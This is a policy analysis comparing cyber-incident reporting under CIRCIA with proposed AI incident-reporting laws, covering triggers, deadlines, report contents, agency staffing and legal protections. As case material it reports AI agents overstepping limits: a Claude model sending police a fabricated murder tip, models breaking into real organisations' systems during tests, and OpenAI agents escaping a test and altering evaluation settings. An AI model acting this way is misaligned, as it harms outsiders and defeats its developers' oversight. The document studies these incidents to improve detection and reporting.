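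In a CIRCIA report, Hugging Face could describe what happened to its systems but not why hundreds of agents had joined in. Only OpenAI had the records to explain that, and CIRCIA would not require it to report an intrusion into someone else's network. OpenAI might have to report a related episode on 19 July, when, according to OpenAI, five agents ran commands on its own research computers and changed the evaluation's settings. OpenAI could argue that this falls under the exclusion for good-faith work at the owner's request. CISA would then have to decide whether an AI agent can act in good faith, which the proposed rule does not address.

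### Waiting for harm or reporting the warning signs

A harm-based trigger is attractive mainly because people can check whether it has been met. Deaths and injuries are usually recorded, whereas "loss of control" requires a judgement that the developer makes first and may prefer not to make. Waiting for harm also keeps the number of reports low. The EU AI Act mostly uses a harm-based trigger, and Sidhu and colleagues find one in most policy-oriented definitions.

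To test what such triggers miss, Gomez and colleagues drew up eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and applied them on paper to ten documented incidents. For each incident, they asked whether the criteria would have flagged it, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time. They also varied the details to see when the result changed. Five incidents would have led to full escalation, two to a lower-level alert and three to no action.

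One of the criteria requires immediate escalation of three kinds of event, even without confirmed harm: help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of model weights, and loss of the developer's control. The researchers reason that a developer can see such an event but often not the harm, because the harm happens on other people's systems. The victims who see it don't know about the event. A law that makes reporting depend on both the event and the harm may therefore produce no report, even if everybody obeys it.

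Three conditions together justify reporting before harm occurs: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without intervention, and no single party can see both the risk and the result. There is a precedent in public health, where countries must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox.

The near-miss criterion also caught an event that a harm-based trigger would probably have missed. Security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes. They obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens, which programs use to prove their identity. The harm was modest, but criminals with the same access could have done far more.

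Ten incidents are too few to show how often either kind of trigger fails, and the researchers applied their own criteria, making judgement calls that others might make differently. Escalating an incident internationally also calls for a higher threshold than reporting it to one's own government. But their argument about stolen weights doesn't depend on the sample size. If spies steal a model, the government can do the most in the first days, before anyone has used it to hurt people, and SB 53 doesn't require a report then.

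Precursor triggers also miss some harms because they still depend on a single event. At the peak, users of the chatbot Grok created about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Each image might seem too minor to report to a national agency, but together they did severe harm. The EU's financial regulations address a similar problem by requiring banks to combine computer incidents that share a root cause.

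Some harms have no clear starting point. OpenAI has disclosed that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A company can't report an ongoing condition as an incident. Gomez and colleagues suggest setting a normal level and reporting unusual rises above it. That would require agreed categories and continuous measurement, so it probably belongs in a separate duty from one that covers events such as stolen weights and escaped agents.

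### How many reports to expect

The precursor trigger in H.R. 9477 could produce the flood of reports that critics of CIRCIA fear. Its first clause covers behaviour expressing that a model is attempting to "obtain unauthorized access to tools, systems, or privileges". This may include a coding agent that tries to open a folder, is denied access and moves on. Across millions of sessions, a developer could record more of these events in a day than the number of reports CISA expects to receive in a year.

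Going back to a harm-based trigger would solve this but lose the most useful warnings. A few limits on the precursor clauses would preserve more of them. The guidance counts only "significant" actions, and the same word could be added to the first clause of H.R. 9477. The bill already limits near misses to events where luck averted the harm.

A law also has to specify how to count incidents. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether repeated failures are one incident or many. If 700 agents join one attack, 700 reports would be absurd, but a single report that gave the number of agents would be very informative. One possible answer, based on the rule for banks, is to require one report for each root cause and an update if the same fault recurs.

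With these limits, report volume should be a much smaller problem for AI than for CIRCIA because so few companies would report. If ten developers each filed one report a week, the agency would receive 520 a year, about 2% of CISA's expected annual total. Even if half were trivial, analysts would read only five unnecessary reports a week.

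## Setting the reporting deadlines

CIRCIA's 72-hour reporting period starts only when a company reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. By then, intruders may have been in its network for months. The AI laws and bills also start the reporting period when a developer learns of an incident, and most set deadlines between 24 hours and 15 days. In several incidents that came to light in 2026, an AI developer took more than two months to notice what its model had done.

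### How CIRCIA's clocks work

A Senate bill that Mark Warner, Marco Rubio and Susan Collins introduced in July 2021 would have required reports within 24 hours. Business groups objected that a company knows little for certain on the first day and needs its security staff to fight the attack. CIRCIA gave companies 72 hours instead and barred CISA from requiring incident reports any sooner. The act does not state a reason for the bar, but the dispute over the 24-hour deadline is the most likely one.

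A longer deadline trades some early warning for accuracy. A report filed on the first day could alert other companies two days earlier than one filed on the third, but if it names the wrong weakness, they will spend those days fixing something the attackers never used. CISA would reduce the need to guess by accepting "unknown at this time" as an answer to some required questions.

CISA chose not to define "reasonably believes", because when a company reaches that belief depends on the facts of each incident. Under its guidance, a company that finds its files locked and a ransom demand has a reasonable belief immediately. A company whose servers are only behaving strangely may first rule out harmless causes, but CISA expects this to take "hours, not days". It also expects technical experts, not executives, to make the judgement. Some commenters wanted the reporting period to start only when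 a company had confirmed the incident. CISA rejected this, reasoning that Congress would have said so if it had meant confirmation.

Suppose an analyst at an electricity company notices odd network traffic at 9 a.m. on Tuesday, and by 3 p.m. she has ruled out a faulty software update and thinks intruders have disrupted the company's systems. The report is due at 3 p.m. on Friday, even if outside investigators need another week to confirm the intrusion.

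The 24-hour deadline for reporting ransom payments is easier to apply because it runs from a payment. CISA would count the 24 hours from when the money leaves the company, even if it goes to an intermediary first, because the company may not know when the attackers receive it.

A company must then send supplemental reports "promptly", which CISA takes to mean as soon as possible. They are due when the company can answer a required question that it had left open, or when it learns that an earlier answer was materially wrong. Identifying the attackers would normally require a supplemental report. Discovering that they had copied 12,000 files instead of 10,000 generally would not, because CISA wants updates on the extent of the damage only when the new figure is orders of magnitude higher. If the company pays a ransom after reporting the incident, it must file the supplemental report within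 24 hours. Without this deadline, a company could delay disclosing a ransom payment by reporting the incident first.

The company's duty to send updates ends when it declares the incident over. Before then, it should have finished its investigation and dealt with the root cause, but it need not have repaired all the damage. The duty resumes if the company later learns something substantial.

### The deadlines in the AI laws and bills

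The table lists each deadline and the event that starts it. The EU deadlines come from the AI Act as adopted in 2024 and apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. For the most powerful general-purpose models, the 2024 text requires reports "without undue delay". Representative Trahan's November revision may change the FRONTIER Act's deadlines.

| Law or bill | Deadline | What starts the clock |
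|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA, cyber incident | 72 hours | Reasonable belief that the incident has occurred |
| CIRCIA, ransom | 24 hours | Payment |
| SB 53 | 15 days | Discovery of the incident |
| SB 53, imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an authority such as the police | Discovery of the risk |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | In the 2025 bill, learning of the incident or of facts that support a reasonable belief |
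| July FRONTIER Act | 72 hours | Learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief |
| July FRONTIER Act, imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a law enforcement agency | Discovery of the incident |
| H.R. 9477 | 7 days, or less if the Secretary of Commerce decides | Knowledge or reasonable belief |
| H.R. 9477, imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm | Faster; the Secretary sets the period | Knowledge or reasonable belief |
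| EU AI Act | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Awareness of the incident |

The July FRONTIER Act's trigger is slightly stricter than CIRCIA's. Under CIRCIA, a company could say that it had seen the evidence but had not yet formed a belief. Under the FRONTIER text on Representative Trahan's website, the clock starts once the developer has learned enough facts to support the belief, even if it has not drawn that conclusion. It is unclear whether a developer has "learned" a fact when an automated monitor flags a transcript on Friday and no employee opens it until Monday. AI developers rely heavily on automated monitoring, so Congress should settle this in the text.

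The bill's 24-hour rule also has a drafting problem. The 72-hour duty applies "except as provided in" the paragraph on imminent danger, and that paragraph mentions only law enforcement. A developer could argue that once it has told law enforcement about a life-threatening incident, it doesn't have to tell Commerce at all. The drafters probably wanted both reports, and a few extra words would make that clear.

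The rule is narrow, too. An AI agent breaking into one company after another may not endanger anybody's life, so its developer would have the full 72 hours. H.R. 9477 would cover this case better because its faster deadline applies to any imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. The bill doesn't specify how much faster, though it does require the Secretary to inform congressional leaders within 48 hours of receiving such a report. The Secretary could also shorten the seven-day deadline for all incidents, whereas CISA has no power to shorten CIRCIA's.

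### The false tip to Philadelphia police

Before a developer can report an incident, it has to notice the event and recognise that the law covers it. The deadlines in the table limit only the time between that recognition and the report. That time can be a small part of the total delay, as an incident in Philadelphia shows.

In July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invented tasks and carried them out on randomly selected web pages. One page described an unsolved murder and had a police tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it remembered seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, but the page did not describe the perpetrator. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but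 had not told it to avoid forms.

The model sent the tip at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The police had not known about it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to detectives.

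The police learned of the tip 81 days after the model sent it, and detection took 72 of those days. Forming a reasonable belief probably took very little time, since anyone reading the transcript could see that the model had submitted the form. Anthropic then took nine days to notify the police, some of which may have gone to investigating several other unintended actions by its models and briefing the White House on those that involved government agencies. Detection accounted for nearly all of the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" that the police called unacceptable.

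Suppose each law or bill had been in force and had covered the tip, and Anthropic reasonably believed on the day it found the tip that a reportable incident had occurred.

| Deadline | Law or bill | Report due | Days after the tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | CIRCIA, RAISE Act, July FRONTIER Act | 1 October | 75 |
| 7 days | H.R. 9477 | 5 October | 79 |
| 15 days | SB 53, EU AI Act | 13 October | 87 |

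A report to the government on 7 October would have been six days late under the 72-hour deadline and two days late under H.R. 9477, but six days early under California's SB 53. These differences matter to the developer's lawyers but much less to the police, because even a 24-hour deadline would have produced a report on 29 September, when the tip was already 73 days old. If Anthropic had found the tip within a week and then used all 15 days that SB 53 allows, it would have reported by 9 August, 50 days before it actually discovered the tip.

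The same pattern appears in three more serious incidents, in which Anthropic's models broke into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The earliest incidents happened in April, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, identified all three incidents the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. Anthropic therefore took at least twelve weeks to detect the earliest intrusions, then about three days to tell the victims. The two organisations it reached had not noticed the intrusions.

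Slow detection is a problem in cybersecurity too, as the SolarWinds attack showed. But many of the incidents CISA wants reported are ransomware attacks, which victims learn about because the attackers have to contact them to get paid. When an AI model sends a false tip during a test, the only trace is a line in a log, among the records of thousands of other test runs.

### Whether 72 hours suits AI incidents

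AI incidents can spread quickly. Fortune (2026) reports that in one of the three intrusions, a harmful software package was online for about an hour. In that time 15 real systems installed it, including a security company's malware scanner, and Claude obtained and used that company's credentials. No report could have stopped those installations, but stolen credentials work until their owner changes them, and other organisations may need to remove the package. Those affected therefore need to hear about the incident within hours or days rather than weeks.

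A warning can also be useful before anyone can explain the incident. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had disclosed a break-in by its own agents, which had escaped a test, the week before. Anthropic found three cases of its own in a day. If an earlier incident at any lab had led to a similar warning in May, Anthropic might have found its April intrusions two months sooner.

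The case for a longer deadline is that working out why a model acted can take weeks. Anthropic could say fairly quickly that its models had reached the internet through a misconfigured test environment at Irregular, an outside testing company. Explaining why they then attacked real systems was harder. One model stopped by itself after deciding that the system it had breached was not part of the exercise, and other developers would want to know why. On 31 August, more than five weeks after finding the intrusions, the company was still conducting an in-depth analysis, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

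If the law requires an explanation within three days, the developer will give its best guess, which may be wrong. Suppose it blames a badly configured test, and other labs respond by fixing their test environments. If the real cause is a tendency the model learned in training, those labs will think they have solved the problem while their models still have that tendency.

Some definitions of an AI incident make the deadline harder to apply because they require the developer to interpret the behaviour as well as observe it. The July FRONTIER Act covers deception only when it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer could study a model's behaviour for a month before accepting that it showed such a risk, and the 72 hours would arguably not begin until then. A short deadline therefore does little good if developers can recognise the event only after a long investigation. The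 72 hours would begin much sooner under clauses based on something visible, such as an agent entering another company's system without permission.

The other argument for waiting, that staff are busy fighting the attack, is weaker for many AI incidents. Anthropic, for example, stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it saw signs that Claude had reached the internet. The argument still applies when someone has stolen a model's weights or an agent is running on computers its developer doesn't control, but those are also the cases in which other people most need a warning.

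On balance, 72 hours is a reasonable deadline for reporting what happened, but it is too short for explaining why. CIRCIA bans deadlines shorter than 72 hours. Copying that ban for AI would be a mistake, because a developer that has stopped a test can usually spare someone to send the government a few facts.

### A first notice followed by fuller reports

Congress could split the report into stages. The developer would send a short notice within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the incident was still going on or had left outsiders exposed. It would add details as it learned them and explain the cause later. Under a 24-hour deadline, Anthropic would have sent a notice of the three intrusions on Saturday 25 July, two days before it contacted the organisations. The receiving agency could then have helped to find the organisation that Anthropic was struggling to reach.

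Early notices will sometimes be wrong. An apparent theft of weights may turn out to be an employee's authorised backup, and the agency may already have alerted other labs. The agency would have to label early warnings as unconfirmed, and developers would need a way to withdraw a mistaken notice without penalty. Otherwise, they would delay the notice until they were certain.

H.R. 9477 comes closer to a staged system than the FRONTIER Act. It directs the Secretary to allow initial reports with incomplete facts and to require supplemental reports as more material information becomes available, including on what the developer is doing to reduce the risk. The July FRONTIER Act lets a developer amend its report "as necessary" but does not clearly require it to. A developer could file a few vague sentences at the 72nd hour and never add to them. Congress could prevent this by copying CISA's approach,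 in which a required question stays open until the company answers it.

Even CISA's approach relies on the company continuing to investigate, because a company that stops looking will have nothing new to report. That is a bigger weakness for AI, where other developers may benefit most from learning the cause. A fixed date for a further report, perhaps 30 days after the first notice, would help even if the developer could say only that it was still investigating. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly asks developers for updates at least every four weeks while a serious incident remains unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

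### A separate duty to look for incidents

A reporting deadline that starts when a developer discovers an incident gives the developer no reason to look for incidents. If one lab reviews every test transcript and another reviews none, only the first will have incidents to report, and the second will appear safer. CIRCIA's reporting duty likewise gives the organizations it covers no reason to look for incidents.

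One remedy is to start the reporting period when the developer should have known about the incident. US health privacy rules do this by treating a data breach as discovered on the first day that reasonable diligence would have revealed it. This discourages companies from ignoring evidence, but it leads to later disputes about when they should have known. Anthropic and a regulator could easily disagree about when a diligent company would have spotted one form among many automated test runs, and the police would still have learned of the tip late.

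Requiring developers to monitor their models addresses the delay more directly. The July FRONTIER Act would partly establish such a duty. Large frontier developers' safety frameworks would have to cover how they identify critical safety incidents, and the annual audit would check whether developers had followed their frameworks. The licensed organisations that assess the largest developers would also report at least every six months on those developers' monitoring, including of models used only internally. The bill sets no time limit for noticing an incident, but the Under Secretary could set a minimum standard when writing the rules for the frameworks. Developers in the lowest tier would have to report incidents but would have no duty to look for them. H.R. 9477 does not explicitly require any developer to monitor its models.

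A workable standard would focus on the riskiest activity. It might require developers to record everything an agent does outside the company during a test, and to review those records within seven days if the agent had live internet access. Under that rule, Anthropic would have had to check the Philadelphia run by 25 July. With a 72-hour reporting deadline, the report would have been due by 28 July, two months before Anthropic found the tip.

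The main difficulty with monitoring is the volume of records. People can't read every transcript, so developers would use software, often another AI model, to pick out the ones worth reading, and it would miss some. A monitoring duty can therefore require only a reasonable system, not perfect detection. Extending the duty to customers' sessions would also mean searching private conversations, which is a good reason to begin with the developer's own tests. Some developers may find it easier to prevent the problem. After the Philadelphia incident, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour.

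An agency would need to know both when an incident happened and when the developer discovered it to tell whether detection was improving. Of these dates, the July FRONTIER Act requires only the first and H.R. 9477 only the second. If reports had to include both, the agency could see whether each developer takes days or months to notice an incident.

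## What a report contains and what the agency does with it

CISA's proposed rule would require companies to report when an incident began, when they detected it, and dozens of other details. The AI bills specify far fewer. CIRCIA also sets deadlines for CISA to pass information on, while the AI bills would mostly let the agency decide what to do with a report.

### What CISA would ask a victim

A CIRCIA report would begin with the company's name, address, sector and a contact person. After that, CISA would want to know:

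- which systems the incident affected, what they do and where they are;
- when the incident began, when the company detected it and, if it is over, when it ended;
- how the intruders got in, including the product and version of any software flaw they used;
- what they did inside the network and what kinds of information they reached;
- which defences the company had, and which of them detected or limited the attack;
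- technical traces, including a copy of any malicious software;
- anything that might identify the attackers;
- the harm to the company's work, and any known effect on national security or public health;
- how the company has responded, and who is helping it.

A company that paid a ransom would add the amount, the payment instructions and whether it got its data back. The instructions are useful because the digital wallet they list may also appear in another victim's report.

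Many commenters on the proposed rule asked for a lighter burden, and this list shows why. King & Spalding warn that companies will probably have to report incidents they are still investigating, and that CISA will not accept incomplete information as an excuse for reporting late. The answers are also sensitive. If a company names an unpatched flaw and describes its defences, anyone who obtains the report could use it to attack the company, possibly while the original intruders are still in its systems.

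CISA's main concession is that companies need to report only information that is available and applicable. But the proposed rule doesn't separate the answers CISA needs for a warning from those that could wait. For example, other companies can use the name of the exploited flaw on the third day, but the victim could report its economic losses a month later because other companies have no use for them.

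The company must also keep its evidence for at least two years after its last required report. This includes messages from the attackers, system logs, copies of computer memory and any investigators' reports. If a hospital files its first report on 1 March 2027 and its last supplemental report on 1 June, it must keep the records until at least 1 June 2029. A company does not have to create records it doesn't already have.

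### Why the wording of the form matters

On 9 November 2026 CISA released a more detailed version of its voluntary form. It asks whether an incident involved malicious software, hacking, an insider, or social engineering (tricking people into giving access). Its questions about attackers' actions now use terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques that the non-profit MITRE maintains. Mascellino reports that CISA expects the better data to help it connect activity that would otherwise look like separate incidents.

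One company might write that intruders "used a stolen password" and another that they "abused a legitimate login". ATT&CK has one name for both, Valid Accounts, so a computer can match the two reports. A single match is weak evidence of a shared attacker, because many attackers use stolen passwords. But if a water utility and two hospitals report the same three techniques in the same order, and the same unfamiliar server appears in all their logs, CISA has good reason to suspect that one group attacked all three.

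AI developers have no equally established vocabulary for what their own models do wrong. MITRE has a related catalogue, ATLAS, but it mainly describes attacks on AI systems, and most control incidents have no attacker. Without common terms, two labs may report the same kind of event differently, one as a "sandbox escape" and the other as a "misconfigured test environment".

### From the portal to a warning

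When a water utility files a CIRCIA report, CISA assigns it a case number, which the utility must quote in any supplemental report. Analysts then have to decide which reports are urgent. If a report concerns an ongoing threat or an unresolved weakness, the act requires CISA to review it immediately for technical details that it can share, along with defensive advice, without identifying the victim. The act sets no deadline for sharing this information.

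CISA must make the information available to the appropriate federal agencies by noon on Friday. For a water utility, these would include the Environmental Protection Agency. The agencies may use the information only for listed purposes, such as identifying a security weakness or preventing deaths or serious economic harm.

CISA must also publish anonymised findings every quarter, and its monthly briefings for congressional leaders must include the known uses of the information. In April 2024 the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress might be interested in whether CISA could produce useful intelligence from the reports. The list of uses should help Congress judge that, since CISA could receive many reports without processing them.

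#### Whether CISA can keep up

CISA lost about a third of its staff, roughly a thousand people, in 2025. *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the agency was preparing to hire about 250 people to rebuild core teams. That would replace about a quarter of those who left.

CISA had requested 122 additional employees for CIRCIA. If all of them did nothing but read reports, each would read about 213 of the 26,000 expected a year, or nearly one every working day. That pace is manageable for routine reports but not for ones that need days of analysis. Some of the 122 would also do other work, such as running the portal or answering companies' questions.

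Companies also have to trust CISA to keep their reports safe. In January 2024, intruders broke into CISA's online tool that held the security plans chemical plants had submitted under federal rules. They used a flaw in Ivanti's remote access software that CISA had just warned other agencies about. CISA found no evidence that they had taken any data, but it told the plants that the intruders might have had access to it. A CIRCIA database would be a more attractive target because it would describe the weaknesses of companies in every critical sector.

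### What the AI bills ask a developer

H.R. 9477, in the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, lists four specific items:

- a description of the incident, behaviour or capability;
- when the developer discovered it;
- any known or suspected cause, including an attacker or a failed safeguard;
- the implications for national security or public safety.

The July FRONTIER Act, in the text on Representative Trahan's website, requires even less. A developer must give the date of the incident, explain why it is a critical safety incident, and say whether it involves a model the developer uses internally.

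The bills' short lists make it easier to report within 72 hours, but they leave out facts an analyst would want first. Neither bill has a separate item for which model was involved, what tools and network access it had, whether it is still running, or which outsiders it affected. The bills let the agency ask for more, though under the FRONTIER Act it would need to issue a regulation to do so.

The form should also require developers to state which safeguards worked. Hoefer expects a collection of reports to show which control failures recur, which safeguards catch them, and which alarming behaviour in tests rarely leads to harm. The agency can learn the last two only if developers report near misses and what prevented harm in each case.

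#### Keeping the evidence

Investigators can examine a hacked server long after an attack, but an AI incident may be impossible to reproduce. An agent given the same instructions may behave differently on a second run, and the developer may have retrained the model by then. The original record of the agent's inputs and actions is therefore the best and often the only evidence.

The October guidance covers this in more detail than either bill. As Hoefer summarises it, developers should preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, analyse the root cause and write an after-action report. They should also keep tamper-resistant logs, which is sensible because an agent under investigation may have had access to the computer that stored them.

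The guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA also recommends single-use infrastructure where possible, meaning computers that developers set up for one test and then discard, so that agents can't use leftover files or connections to coordinate. A developer that discards the computers before copying their logs could destroy the evidence it needs to investigate an incident.

Neither bill requires developers to preserve evidence of an incident. Under H.R. 9477, the Secretary could demand records but could not obtain any the developer had already deleted. Congress could copy CIRCIA's two-year preservation period and add a list of AI records to keep: the agent's full transcript, its instructions, the settings of the test environment, and a copy of the exact version of the model. CIRCIA does not make companies create records, so Congress would also have to require logging for the riskiest tests.

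### Who hears about an AI incident

The table compares what each law or bill requires after a report arrives.

| Step | CIRCIA | H.R. 9477 | July FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | Immediate if a threat is ongoing | No express duty | Every developer's report; no deadline |
| Sharing with other agencies | Within 24 hours | Optional | No express duty, but state attorneys general may opt in |
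| Warning others | Anonymised technical details and defensive advice | No express duty | No express duty |
| Statistics | Public, every quarter | None | To Congress and the President, every year |
| Telling Congress about incidents | Monthly briefings | Within 48 hours if there is an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm; within 30 days for supplemental reports | Only through the annual report |

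H.R. 9477 informs Congress fastest. The notices go to the four party leaders and the chairs of six committees, but not to the committees' senior minority members. In what looks like a drafting mistake, the 30-day notice applies to reports under "paragraph (2)", which in that subsection means supplemental reports. If a developer files a non-urgent report and never updates it, the Secretary does not have to tell Congress about it.

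The July FRONTIER Act allows only staff with "a specific need to know" to see a report. That precaution is reasonable, since a report might explain how to defeat a model's safeguards, but it is hard to reconcile with letting every state attorney general opt in to receive copies. A cautious official might also treat the limit as a reason not to warn other developers, although it applies to the reports themselves and not to every lesson the agency draws from them.

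Both bills would probably allow warnings. H.R. 9477 expressly preserves the use of reports to prevent risks to national security or public safety. But if the agency is only permitted to warn people, it can delay a warning while its lawyers consult the developer's lawyers. Congress could require the agency to decide within, say, 48 hours of an urgent report whether others need a warning, and to record its reasons if it sends none.

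### Anonymous statistics from five companies

The FRONTIER Act's annual report, due from 1 January 2028, would contain "anonymized and aggregated information" about critical safety incidents. CISA can anonymise its figures easily because a hospital's report is one among thousands. Frontier developers would be much harder to anonymise because there are so few of them.

Suppose the annual report lists nine cases in which a developer lost control of a model. Lab A knows that it filed four, and Lab B has publicly disclosed another four. Lab A can work out that one of its few remaining rivals reported the ninth, and a news report or a sudden product delay may reveal which one. Statistical agencies often avoid this problem by withholding figures that come from very few companies or mostly from one. If five labs file nearly all the reports, the agency would have to withhold most of its figures.

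Even accurate totals would be hard to interpret, because some labs look harder for incidents than others. An annual summary is also slow. An incident in January 2028 might not appear until January 2029, after developers had released several new models.

The agency would do better to publish short accounts of what failed. It could report, for example, that an agent found and used a live government website when the practice copy failed to load, and advise developers to block live sites during such tests. Readers might guess the company, but they would learn something useful either way. The bill would limit such accounts, because it bars the annual report from including anything that would compromise a developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms". A broad reading of that phrase could exclude a description of the safeguard that failed.

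When a developer has already disclosed an incident, the agency has no reason to withhold the developer's name. For undisclosed incidents, the agency could give the other frontier developers a fuller confidential account. Some of them would guess the source, so the agency should tell developers before they report that it can't guarantee anonymity.

### What the agency needs on the first day

If the statute sets the start date, developers may start sending reports before the agency is ready. A web form would be enough for a first notice, but the agency would also need a secure way to receive large log files, and someone on duty on weekends. It would have to check who sent each report, since an impostor could file a false one to damage a rival. The July FRONTIER Act would make these checks easier by requiring large frontier developers to register three contacts each. The agency could also send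 warnings to those contacts.

Finding people who can interpret the evidence will be harder. An agent's log can run to thousands of pages of commands, error messages and the model's written reasoning. An analyst has to work out whether the agent misunderstood its task, followed a hidden instruction or knowingly bypassed a restriction. AI models can help search the logs, but the agency should not rely only on a model from the developer that filed the report, because that model might have the same fault as the one under investigation.

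Analysts will also have to start without settled methods. A May 2026 workshop brought together more than 400 people from government, industry and universities. The resulting bulletin, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists topics for future work that include evidence collection, information sharing, and who is responsible for what among developers, deployers and users.

Slides from the same workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish incident reporting, a formal notice to a government body, from information sharing, which is continuous and runs in several directions. The AI bills establish incident reporting but mostly leave information sharing to the agency's discretion. Developers that get no response to a detailed report will probably include less detail in the next one.

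A basic reply would take little effort. Within a week, the agency could tell the developer whether anyone else had reported something similar, whether it had sent a warning, and which further facts would help. Developers should still contact the victims they can identify. The agency can focus on victims the developer can't identify and on other labs that may unknowingly have the same problem.

### How many people this would take

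The number of staff depends mainly on how many reports arrive and how many need a full investigation. The estimates below are illustrations rather than forecasts, and they assume that:

- ten developers file reports;
- an analyst spends four hours on each report and two hours on each of two later updates;
- a full investigation, including any warning, takes 200 hours;
- each analyst has 1,500 working hours a year for reports;
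- one extra person is on duty at all times, which takes 8,760 hours a year, or about six people.

The share of reports that need a full investigation falls as the number rises, because a broader definition mostly adds minor events.

| Reports from each developer | Reports a year | Full investigations | Hours, excluding duty cover | Total staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One a quarter | 40 | 20 (half) | 4,320 | About 9 |
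| One a week | 520 | 52 (a tenth) | 14,560 | About 16 |
| One a day | 3,650 | 73 (one in fifty) | 43,800 | About 35 |

The lowest rate might fit a law that requires reports only after harm occurs, and the middle rate might fit one that also covers warning signs but excludes trivial events. The highest could result from a broad reading of H.R. 9477, under which developers would report many blocked attempts to open a file. At that rate, routine reading and updates would take up two-thirds of the analysts' time.

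The least certain assumption is the length of an investigation. If each took 400 hours, the middle case would need about 22 people instead of 16. Incidents also come in clusters, as they did in July 2026, when OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records and find three more incidents. Five serious incidents in one week would occupy all the analysts in the middle case for more than three weeks, so the agency would need an arrangement to borrow staff.

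Notices to Congress would add to the work. If every report in the middle case led to two updates, H.R. 9477 would require the Secretary to notify the ten congressional leaders and chairs of 1,040 supplemental reports a year, or twenty a week. A weekly list would be easier to read than separate notices.

Even the highest estimate is far below the 122 employees CISA requested for CIRCIA, so the cost should not stop Congress from creating such an office. Recruitment might be a bigger obstacle, because frontier developers want to hire the people best able to read these logs and usually pay much more than the government does.

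## Protecting candid reports and enforcing the duty

A candid report of an AI incident explains what failed, when the developer found out and what its engineers knew. As Hoefer points out, such a report could be as useful to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. The developer's lawyers know this and will probably read the report before it is submitted. CIRCIA encourages candour by restricting how others can use a report, and it withdraws some of that protection from companies that refuse to cooperate.

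### CIRCIA protects the report but not the facts

Suppose a hospital reports to CISA that intruders have locked its patient records. It admits that they got in through a remote access tool that its staff had put off updating for months. The U.S. Code gives the hospital four main protections:

1. Journalists and members of the public cannot obtain the report under the Freedom of Information Act or similar state and local laws.
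2. Patients who sue the hospital cannot use the report as evidence or demand a copy. Nor can they demand drafts, emails or other records that the hospital created solely to prepare the report.
3. Federal, state and local regulators cannot act against the hospital using information that they obtained solely through its report to CISA.
4. Sending the report to CISA does not waive any legal privilege, such as the right to keep a lawyer's advice out of court.

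The act also stops anyone from suing a company merely for filing a report. Without this protection, a supplier might sue the hospital for breaking a confidentiality agreement by naming the supplier's product. Patients could still sue the hospital over the attack itself.

Those patients could still demand the server logs, the update schedule and the emails in which staff agreed to delay the update, because the hospital did not create any of these solely for CISA. They could also demand a memo written for both CISA and the hospital's board. They could therefore prove everything in the report without seeing it, though it would take more work.

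The limit on regulators also has gaps. A regulator that reads about the attack in a newspaper can start its own investigation. The limit does not apply if the regulator accepts a report to CISA as meeting its own reporting requirement. Reports may also inform new cybersecurity rules, so a regulator that could not fine this hospital might still require every hospital to update its remote access tools within a month.

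CIRCIA's protections do less for the investigation that a good report depends on. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, argues that companies and insurers trying to limit their liability sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers, and then suppress investigators' findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. The paper cites evidence of this from cyber insurance and argues that there is no reason to expect AI to be different.

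A company that fears a lawsuit may ask its investigators to put less in writing, because an ordinary investigation report has uses beyond the lawsuit and the other side can therefore obtain it. The company can sometimes prevent that by having its lawyers direct the investigation under privilege, and CIRCIA lets it share the findings with CISA without giving up that privilege. But the lawyers would decide what the investigators wrote down, and they might not ask the questions that other companies most need answered.

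### What happens to a company that does not report

If news coverage or government information gives CISA reason to believe that a company has failed to report an incident or a ransom payment, its director may first ask the company about it. If the company has not answered adequately after 72 hours, the director may issue a subpoena. If the company defies it, the director may refer the matter to the Attorney General, who can ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena. The court can punish continued refusal as contempt.

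Suppose CISA reads about an attack on a pipeline company and sends it a request for information at noon on 1 March. CISA can issue a subpoena from noon on 4 March, but a court case could then take months. The act sets no fine for missing the original deadline. It also requires the director to consider how hard it was to recognise the incident and how familiar the company was with CISA's procedures, so a company that is confused and new to the process can expect some leniency.

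The director must personally decide on every subpoena, which would limit how many CISA could issue to some 316,000 covered entities. State and local government bodies are exempt from all these steps. A city that runs its own water system may therefore have a reporting duty that CISA cannot enforce.

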